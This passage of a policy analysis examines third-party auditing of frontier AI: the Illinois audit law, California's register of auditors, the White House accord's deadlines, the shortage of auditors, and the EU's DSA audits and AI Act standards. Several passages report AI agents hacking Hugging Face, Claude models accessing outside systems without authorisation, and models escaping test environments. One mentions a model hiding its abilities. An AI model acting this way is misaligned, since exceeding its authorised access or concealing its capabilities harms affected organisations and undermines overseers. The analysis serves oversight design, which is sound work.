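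Cotra thinks the industry will eventually need shared, enforced standards. To write them, people would first have to know how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and whether those measures work. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much as they can. Developers could then copy one another's successful methods, and scientists with no stake in faster progress could help set standards. Readers could also judge how well an evaluator had done its job, so a company would gain less by inviting a friendly one.

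METR doubts that Anthropic's risk assessment would have detected a higher risk, which supports Cotra's point. Under the Illinois law, an auditor could confirm that a company had completed every step of such an assessment and report full compliance, even if the assessment could not have detected the danger.

The law does little to produce the evidence Cotra wants. Developers must publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, and auditors must describe their methods and the kind of information they saw, but the underlying evidence can stay secret. Illinois mostly requires auditors to analyse existing evidence. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes this from generating new facts and suggests that the two may require different skills.

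Cotra's argument is weaker for the parts of the law that do not concern loss of control. Auditors can already check whether a company restricts access to its model weights, using methods that security auditors apply to other valuable data. Evaluators also agree more about which AI capabilities would be dangerous for chemical and biological weapons than they do in most other areas. Cotra does not oppose audits, and an auditor could examine both subjects in 2028 while researchers continued to investigate loss of control.

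### Replies to the standards-first argument

Supporters of the law reply that the audit does not need an agreed measure of safety, because the auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own published plan. NYU Stern's centre calls this "relatively modest", and the law firm Akerman called the bill "intentionally modest". If a company has promised to test each model before release, an auditor can compare the test and release dates without settling any scientific dispute.

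This reply leaves out the ban on misleading statements, which is also in the audited section. Suppose a developer tells the public that its model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus. To judge whether that statement was misleading, an auditor might have to examine the evidence for it, including the design of the company's tests. The audit would then depend on the scientific judgments that supporters say it avoids.

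NYU Stern's centre also argues that the delay until 2028 gives everyone enough time to prepare. Pritzker signed the law almost 18 months before the first audit obligations begin. ISO published its requirements for AI management systems in December 2023 and its rules for the bodies that certify them in July 2025, 19 months later, even though it could build on existing rules for certifying other management systems. A complete standard for frontier audits therefore seems unlikely by January 2028. A shorter document on sampling, evidence and degrees of assurance would be more realistic, and developers could try it out in the voluntary trial audits that Levi and colleagues suggest.

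The most ambitious reply is that a legal requirement will itself create standards, because firms will not develop methods for audits that nobody buys. Without a requirement, NetChoice's proposed study could keep finding a shortage of auditors that persists because nobody has to hire one.

Malackowski and Malackowski give historical examples of standards that grew out of a practical need. In 1894, when electrical faults were burning down buildings, an insurance investigator opened the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Earlier, the Chicago Board of Trade had introduced standard grades for grain so that buyers no longer had to inspect every load. Linford & Co's *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* adds a recent example, SOC 2 reports, in which auditors assess software suppliers' security. No law required these reports, but large customers began to demand them, and within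 a few years suppliers could hardly win big contracts without one.

In all three cases, the demand came from people who would lose money if the inspection was poor. An insurer had to pay for the fire, and a grain buyer was left with the bad grain. In Illinois, the audited company buys the audit, and it needs a report but has no reason to want a strict one. New York City's hiring law also created a market for audits by requiring them, and auditors still disagreed about a simple calculation more than a year after the law took effect.

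Malackowski and Malackowski also claim that someone first finds a way to measure a new technology and a profession then forms around the measurement, an order that they say "never varies." If so, their examples support Cotra's position at least as much as Illinois's. US financial auditing, which they also cite, is a better precedent for a legal mandate, though its standards took decades to reach their present form.

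### Vague promises are easy to keep

The reply that companies need only follow their own plans works best if those plans contain something an auditor can check. NYU Stern's centre, which supports the law, warns that several published frameworks include commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor could not find a company in breach of this commitment, because "may" makes seeking input optional.

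The table shows how an auditor might deal with three versions of a promise about biological weapons.

| Promise in the framework | Work for the auditor | What a clean result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| "We may consult outside experts about biological risks." | Reading the sentence | Nothing |
| "An outside laboratory will test every new model for biological risks before release." | Comparing contracts and test reports with release dates | The tests took place, whatever they found |
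| "We will not release a model that raises novices' success rate on a fixed set of laboratory tasks by more than 10 percentage points." | Checking the design of the experiment, repeating part of it and confirming that the company released the tested version | The model stayed within the company's limit, which may be too generous |

A company that makes the first promise gets a cheap audit and a clean report, while a competitor that makes the third pays for weeks of expert work. If the competitor exceeds its limit even once, it must publish an auditor's account of the failure and may owe the state up to $1 million. A customer comparing the two reports might choose the company that promised nothing of substance. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. That risk gives their lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording. The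 Center for Democracy and Technology fears that badly designed assessment systems could protect AI companies more than the public, and rewarding vague promises would be one way to do that.

The law limits vagueness somewhat. A framework must describe the company's approach to all ten subjects, so an auditor could report that a single sentence about consulting experts doesn't describe an approach. An auditor who follows ISAE 3000 should also refuse to use such a sentence as a criterion, since the standard rules out vague expectations. But the company can look for a less demanding auditor the following year. It also has a reason to be vague from the start, because it would have to explain itself publicly if it later weakened a precise promise.

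NYU Stern's centre wants other states to set substantive standards for what a framework must contain. Illinois could also amend its own law. The state's emergency management agency must publish its first annual report, with any recommended changes, by 1 January 2029. Because the law sets no deadline for completing the first audits, the agency may have to write that report before seeing any.

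## Licensing auditors and the White House accord

From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers to hire auditors, but it will not license the auditors. California has started by creating a public register of auditors and a process for writing their standards. The federal government prefers a voluntary approach. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that includes external audits. In December, the companies set dates for hiring the auditors but not for finishing the audits.

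### Licences before criteria

California's legislature passed two bills that work together, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency is to convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that would audit AI developers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. The coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the bills, lists both among the laws enacted in 2026.

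Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend a bill for licensing IVOs, and legislators could consider that bill in early 2027.

A state can begin licensing auditors before anyone agrees how dangerous a model may be, because it can reject an auditor for owning shares in the developer without settling that question. Licensing also gives buyers a register to consult, which Illinois does not offer, and lets the state remove auditors who do bad work. NTIA's *ecosystem requirements* cites research on auditing in several sectors, including pharmaceuticals and aviation, that supports training, standardisation and accreditation for outside AI auditors.

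Auditors' competence is harder to test before someone decides what their work consists of. Suppose two firms apply to join the register. One has sampled companies' records for 20 years but has never tested a language model. The other specializes in finding ways to make models fail but has never audited a company's procedures. If the state admits both, buyers will learn little about auditors' skill from the register. If it rejects both, it may have nobody left to perform audits. SB 813's working groups will have to decide what the work includes before the register can do much more than screen out conflicts of interest.

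A licence also cannot make the tests reliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls AI assessment an open technical and policy challenge, because evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend and people disagree about which risks matter most. Two registered auditors could still reach different conclusions about the same model.

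### A federal bill with uncertain prospects

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act in Congress would require the largest AI companies to have their language models independently audited. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed this part of the bill in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had previously supported state AI laws but never a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

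The bill faces considerable obstacles. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Congress has also tried to override state AI laws, so a future federal law could replace the state systems instead of adding to them.

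### What the six companies signed

Trump published the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

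1. **Controls** to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
2. **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them.

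The board committee could help when managers ignore their staff. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. Directors who heard such concerns directly might have intervened.

The accord lists what an auditor should examine but provides almost no criteria for judging it. It doesn't define a working control or set an acceptable failure rate. The closest it comes to a criterion is a request that companies ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Read literally, this permits no failures, and at least one signatory would already have failed to meet it. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta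 had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

An auditor cannot confirm by testing that a model will never do this. As in the chatbot example, 3,000 tests without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost one in 1,000. If the company's agents perform a million tasks a day, that rate would mean nearly 1,000 intrusions a day. The auditor would also have to decide what counts as "unintended", for example if an agent logs in to a database with a password that an engineer had left in a shared file.

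The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which may lead to more precise criteria. But auditors would then be judging the companies by criteria the companies wrote themselves.

### Enforcement by reputation

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. The accord leaves open whether the steps could later become law.

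Academics disagreed about this approach. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, also at the university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

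Within a week, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The companies later agreed on their deadlines with this task force.

### The December deadlines

The White House published the dates on 3 December, four weeks before the first one. The table gives the commitments as Stan lists them, with their likely consequences for an auditor.

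| Deadline | Commitment | Consequence for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Developers compete with audit firms for the same specialists |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract is enough; there is no date for finishing the audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Some controls may still be plans |
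| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The auditor may start work before the standards exist |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | The committee may meet before the auditor has reported |

This order is awkward, because an auditor should know the criteria before agreeing to apply them. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December may still have a month to write the standards for its own controls, and it has a reason to make them easy to meet. The auditor could refuse to sign until the standards are ready, but then the company would miss the hiring deadline.

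The board committee may also have little to review. An AAL-1 audit, the shallowest of the four AI Assurance Levels, takes a few weeks to a few months. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have 31 days before the committee's target date. Even a fast auditor could hardly establish in that time whether new controls work reliably.

If the standards take effect on 31 January 2027 and the auditor collects evidence for three months, that work will end on 30 April. A report that then took 113 days, as long as METR's slowest review of Anthropic, would appear on 21 August, almost eight months after the company met its hiring deadline. The company may have released several models in between. The company could also let the audit run for two years without breaking its promise.

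### Who counts as an auditor

Desai, the head of Schellman, argues that two developers could both meet the accord's commitment to have an external auditor by 31 December, yet receive audits of very different quality. One might hire an experienced, accredited firm and give it broad access. The other might hire an unaccredited firm, limit its audit to a few safeguards and pay it to assess controls the firm had helped design.

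Desai wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the assessors' work. Desai also wants assessors to publish their methods and state what they did not examine. Stricter requirements would probably exclude some of Schellman's competitors, but the gap exists regardless of who points it out. Desai recommends accreditation only "where appropriate". Accreditation in ordinary computer security, for example, would not show that a firm can detect a model hiding its abilities.

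The signatories and the administration had defended the accord in more general terms before Desai wrote. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start" and said the companies would do other things too. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). These arguments explain why the accord is short and voluntary, but not why it leaves out a basic rule against auditing one's own work, which would fit in one sentence.

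Trump also told reporters that the models are so complex that it was very hard for someone to come in and examine them. This argument against relying on government inspectors applies equally to the external auditors the accord asks companies to hire. If he is right, the auditors' qualifications matter more.

California's register could fill part of the gap, since most of the signatories have their headquarters there. However, the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". If California regulated only people who call their work an audit, a company could hire an unregistered evaluator and publish a "review" that most readers would take for an audit. The state can prevent this by defining an audit by what the examiner does.

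### Few people can do the work

NTIA calls the supply of qualified auditors, red-teamers and key staff inside AI companies the "linchpin" of robust evaluations. There is no agreed list of organizations that can audit a frontier developer. Evaluation laboratories can test models and accounting firms can check controls, but Desai argues that neither skill automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system.

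The AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and the company behind AIUC-1 now jointly offer a SOC 2 security examination paired with AIUC-1 certification, according to Desai. This may increase the number of firms able to assess business software, but it will do less for audits of frontier developers.

The shortage is worse if Maurice Chiodo is right that every role at a developer needs a counterpart among the auditors. Chiodo told Krywko that nobody can audit a role without one. If a developer has separate specialists in training data, initial training, later safety training, computer security, testing, filters, product design and incident response, its auditors would need at least eight kinds of expertise. The five-person team in the earlier AAL-1 illustration could provide them only if some members covered more than one role.

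The scarcest skill limits how many such teams can work at once. Six teams would need 48 people, which seems manageable when a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. But if only three independent experts know how to examine large-scale safety training, there can be only three complete teams at a time. Confidentiality makes the shortage worse, because a developer may not want an expert who has just examined a competitor's training methods. Anthropic already separates METR's embedded team from the rest of METR to prevent leaks.

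Chiodo's rule is probably too strict for some of the work. An auditor can check whether a manager approved a model's release without being able to train a model. The rule makes more sense when an auditor must judge whether the developer chose the right safety test. The accord's question of whether the controls are working involves both kinds of task. Companies could therefore ease the shortage by giving routine checks to general auditors and reserving specialists for technical judgments.

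### Price and quality under a deadline

A deadline increases demand for auditors immediately, but training new ones takes much longer. The accord makes auditors even harder to find by giving companies the same date for forming internal safety teams. A developer that hires an evaluator from an audit laboratory may meet its safety-team commitment but make the audit commitment harder for every company to meet.

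Suppose 20 people are qualified to audit frontier developers, and a thorough audit takes five of them 26 weeks. They can audit four of the six companies in the first half of 2027 and the other two in the second half. All six can still sign contracts by the 31 December hiring deadline, so checking whether they met it would not reveal the delay caused by the shortage of auditors.

If the White House required all six to finish by the end of June, the 20 auditors would have 520 staff-weeks to divide among them. Each company would get about 87, a third less than a thorough audit needs. The auditors could do fewer interviews and draw smaller samples, or the companies could hire less qualified people to make up the difference. A deadline would therefore shorten the wait but make the audits less thorough, unless it gave the companies enough time to train more auditors. Makers of medical devices in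 Europe have faced a similar bottleneck because there were too few notified bodies.

Competition for the 20 auditors would also raise their fees. If a thorough audit normally cost $1 million, a large developer could easily pay two or three times that. But a company that only needs to name an auditor could choose a cheap, unqualified firm, which limits what qualified auditors can charge. A licensing rule that excluded unqualified firms would protect quality, but it would remove this limit on fees until more auditors qualified. Higher fees would hurt smaller developers most, and Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for them would leave gaps across the market.

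Staggered deadlines would ease the pressure. Two companies could begin in January, two in April and two in July, with the riskiest first, and new auditors could learn by working alongside experienced ones. The companies could also pay for training, though the auditors might then owe their careers to the firms they examine.

### Verification in California

California could use state officials as well as private auditors. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, but gives public bodies powers to verify what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and 11 others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers how to put this approach into practice.

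The Carnegie report describes how quickly AI changes, so that a government acting too early may lock in policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. Licensing poses the same dilemma, since a register that tested auditors on the methods of 2026 could exclude those using better methods in 2028. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules, and the working groups under SB 813 could use that evidence when they write standards for auditors.

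Three choices that the Carnegie report identifies would affect this work:

- **Which companies the rules cover.** Adding companies increases the demand for verification. California could begin with the developers that pose the greatest risks and expand as more qualified people become available.
- **How detailed developers' frameworks must be.** As with Illinois's audits, officials can check precise promises but not vague ones.
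- **How the state sorts incident reports.** Suppose a developer says its controls stop agents from leaving the test environment, and then reports three escapes in a month. Officials could investigate that control first instead of spending the same effort on every claim.

Incident reports would be especially useful because they describe what happened outside a planned test. But they depend on the company noticing and reporting the incident, and Anthropic overlooked one for months. The Carnegie report recommends ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

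The state will have to compete for people to do this work. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

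## European audits of platforms and of high-risk AI

NetChoice wanted Illinois to wait for standards before requiring audits. The European Union has tried both approaches. The Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, has required yearly audits of the largest services since 2023, although nobody had settled what compliance with many of its rules meant in practice. For high-risk AI, the EU planned to have detailed technical standards ready before the rules took effect. The standards were late, so legislators postponed the rules.

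### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, to hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with dozens of duties, such as handling complaints about removed posts, labelling advertisements and explaining how recommender systems choose which posts or videos a user sees. Articles 34 and 35 also require these companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to children.

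Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes the law's limits on conflicts of interest. An auditor must not have sold the platform services other than auditing in the previous 12 months, may not work for the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the audit's result.

The rules for conducting the audits are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). It requires reasonable, not limited, assurance. For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

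- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the platform used.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which must be negative if the conclusion on even one duty is negative. A platform with 80 duties and an independent 97 per cent chance of complying with each would avoid a negative opinion only 9 per cent of the time. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts negative results for 18 of the 19 services in the first round, so readers have to look at the conclusions on individual duties to learn much.

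### Platforms supply the criteria

Many of these duties are vaguely worded. For example, platforms must handle complaints in a "timely" manner and suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. The Commission's regulation requires each platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and requires the auditor to base the audit criteria on them.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the accounting firm EY, when auditing Facebook, copied its criteria from the text of the Digital Services Act (DSA) and added "management's definition" where Facebook had one. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, said that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined a timely decision on a complaint as one made within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" as seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour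 block that Holznagel considers surprisingly lenient.

Suppose one platform sets itself a limit of 72 hours to answer complaints and takes 70, while another sets a limit of 24 hours and takes 30. Only the slower platform passes, because each is audited against its own limit. The auditor can remark that 72 hours is too long, but the platform still gets a positive conclusion.

Holznagel argues that auditors must interpret the law themselves, because otherwise they only check whether a platform follows its own reading of it. Auditors would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, and Holznagel thinks these disagreements would help people work out what the law requires. EY's caution is understandable, though, since an auditor who invented a 24-hour limit would fail a client for breaking a rule no regulator had stated.

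Where a requirement has no set benchmark, an auditor can sometimes use a recognised measure. FTI Consulting, which audited X, ran readability tests to judge whether the platform's terms and conditions were in plain language, and it published the benchmark it used.

### The first round of reports

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The other two audits were of X and Wikipedia, which hired Holistic AI, a firm that had also produced many of New York's bias audits. Zornetta reports that the auditors of all the platforms except these two used ISAE 3000, the general standard that an Illinois auditor could also adopt.

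The table shows some of Zornetta's counts of duties in the first round. "No conclusion" combines duties the Commission was investigating with those for which the auditor lacked evidence.

| Service | Auditor | Complied | Partly complied | Did not comply | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple App Store | EY | 77 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| X | FTI Consulting | 72 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
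| TikTok | KPMG | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Facebook | EY | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | 46 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| AliExpress | KPMG | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Booking.com | Deloitte | 33 | 0 | 17 | 30 |

In Zornetta's figures for all 19 services, 3 per cent of the conclusions were "did not comply" and 8 per cent were "partly complied". The regulation has no "partly complied" category, so these figures make the results look milder than they were. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives 11 per cent negative conclusions for the same round. This equals the sum of Zornetta's two categories, so most of the "partly" results were probably formal findings of non-compliance.

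The table does not reliably show which platform behaved best, because the auditors used different methods and the platforms chose different benchmarks. Zornetta adds that the reports did not all cover the same period. Most auditors also relied heavily on the platforms' own documents and processes, with little evidence of independent testing.

### Testing recommender systems

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes four audit reports in which auditors tested the same duty in different ways. The DSA requires platforms that offer several recommendation options to let users switch between them. For YouTube, EY changed the settings and compared the recommendations before and after. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reported only that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG, which audited TikTok, said it could not tell whether the settings had worked throughout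 the audited period because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its system.

KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted such limits, while other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better evidence. But someone reading the public reports could easily conclude that a platform performed worse when its auditor was just more candid.

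Auditors also differed in how they assessed a rule against showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which applies when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is under 18. EY wrote that YouTube classified minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy" but gave no error rate. For Meta's platforms, reasonable certainty depended on the age users had entered, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 19 would count as an adult without affecting the result. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms disclose influencer advertising and found that all eight had passed, although the auditors seemed to understand the duty differently.

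Auditors need more than a platform's documentation to establish how its recommender system works. Solarova and colleagues cite research which found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. They want auditors to create simulated users, have them behave in controlled ways and record what the system recommends.

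The Commission's regulation permits such experiments but requires tests only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. In its YouTube report, EY said it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Holznagel calls this a white flag, because recommender systems are among the main sources of the risks that the DSA was meant to reduce.

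### Auditors who wait for the regulator

EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was already investigating them and might have evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

The DSA allows gaps in an audit, but an auditor who cannot examine something must explain why (the text is reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Holznagel argues that an open investigation does not prevent an auditor from examining a duty, particularly since EY said that Meta had cooperated fully. Leaving out the duties under investigation means that readers get no independent opinion on those that most worry the regulator.

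FTI examined how X managed systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating the same subject. FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk management. The firm found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected these risks. X also said it had separately assessed risks from its use of data, but it never provided that assessment.

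X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. The DSA allows platforms to switch auditors, which can protect independence. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X, however, replaced FTI, which had been critical, with BDO, a member of the industry group that had advised auditors to say nothing about the disputed points. In the second round, BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

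Even FTI missed a serious problem. Zornetta notes that FTI found X compliant with the duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, including the duty to give researchers access.

### Audit lag and cost

Readers see the results of these audits months after the audited period ends. FTI Consulting's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) covers X up to 23 August 2024, and FTI finished its work three days later. The deadline for publication was 28 November, 97 days after the end of the audited period. Most of this lag came from the law's timetable rather than the auditor, because platforms publish the report three months after the audit is complete, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

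The lag can be much longer. EY's second audit of Google's services covered June 2024 to May 2025, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* says second-round reports appeared in late November and early December. That was about six months after the audit period ended, a longer wait than for any of METR's reviews of Anthropic, and some of the evidence was 18 months old by then. A recommender system that learns continuously from new data may have changed many times in the meantime. An old report can still help the Commission punish a past violation, but it is weak evidence of what users see today.

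Platforms do not generally disclose what they pay their auditors. The best-known official figure is the €58.2 million in fees that, according to Euronews (2025), the Commission charged the largest platforms to fund its own supervision in 2025. Platforms pay this fee in addition to their auditors' bills. The fee is capped at 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide profit, so a company with a profit of €1 billion would pay at most €500,000.

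### What changed in later rounds

KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, found better results in the second round. Positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 per cent and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. Negative conclusions on recommender systems disappeared, though auditors still wanted platforms to explain how much weight their systems give to different factors. But the negative share rose from 15 to 43 per cent on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided.

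Some of the improvement may reflect changes in auditors or methods. After X replaced its auditor, FTI, it no longer had any negative conclusions on individual duties. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform. The size of this change is uncertain because Wikipedia's auditor had given one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article.

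The third round of reports came out in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compared their protection of children with guidelines the Commission had published in July 2025. These guidelines give auditors a firmer benchmark than a platform's own definition, but they do not guarantee compliance. Pornhub again refused to verify users' ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

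In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT must meet the extra duties that come with designation by the end of December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The Commission's regulation allows a year from that date for the first audit report, and publication could take another three months, until spring 2028.

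The regulation already advises auditors of language models to examine the company's own controls first and, especially if those are weak, to combine other methods such as analysing records and running tests in simulated environments. It sets no limit on how often a chatbot may give a dangerous answer.

### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows the system the EU has long used for products such as toys and lifts. The law sets broad requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, suitable training data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. European standards bodies then work out the technical details in harmonised standards.

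When the Commission lists a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must assume that their systems meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. A company may use another method but must show that it works equally well. Under a standard, the meaning of a word such as "appropriate" no longer depends on the company's own definition, so the company is spared the argument over meaning that Facebook's auditor avoided.

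Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric system, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
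| Biometric system, if there is no such standard or the provider has applied only part of it | A notified body |
| AI in a product already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device | Whoever must assess the product under those laws, often a notified body |

A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. It examines the provider's quality management and technical documents, and can ask for training data and further tests. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

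The existence of a standard can therefore decide whether anyone outside the company examines a biometric system. Suppose a company sells software that picks out faces in a crowd at a railway station. If no harmonised standard exists, it must go to a notified body. Once the Commission lists suitable standards, the company can apply them, assess the same software itself and sign a declaration that it complies. (The Commission can also issue "common specifications" as a substitute for missing standards, with the same effect.)

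The argument for letting companies assess their own systems is that a competent company can measure errors if a standard specifies how. This frees notified bodies, which already have long queues for medical devices, for harder cases. Even with a standard, though, a company under pressure to launch might choose easy test images or ignore a bad result, and no outsider would have to check the work before the software went on sale.

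In Europe, providers of hiring software can assess their own systems, whether or not a standard exists. New York's rules are narrower but require an independent auditor. A vendor selling the same program in both places could need an independent auditor to calculate the program's impact ratios for New York, while checking its data, accuracy and human oversight itself for Europe.

The AI Act addresses changes to a system more directly than New York's one-year limit does. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, even if the notified body's certificate has not expired. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

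### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline. The first public consultation on a draft, the one for quality management, began only in October 2025. That month the two bodies agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the most delayed standards. Small groups of experts would finish the drafts, and a standard could skip the final vote if it had enough support in the consultation. The bodies aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, but most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

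In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It said that the standards and official guidance were late, and that many countries were behind in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act needs. Applying the rules without them, it argued, would make compliance more expensive and less certain.

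The Commission's original plan was for the rules to start some months after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final date in case this took too long. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which let companies plan. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027**, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometrics.
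- **2 August 2028**, instead of 2 August 2027, for AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

The delay gives standards bodies 16 more months for the listed uses, but people affected by these systems must wait that much longer for protection. Because the dates are fixed, the standards could be late again. If they are, providers of biometric systems will have to use notified bodies, and other providers will have to interpret the broad requirements themselves, much as platforms did under the DSA.

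### Estimates of what compliance costs

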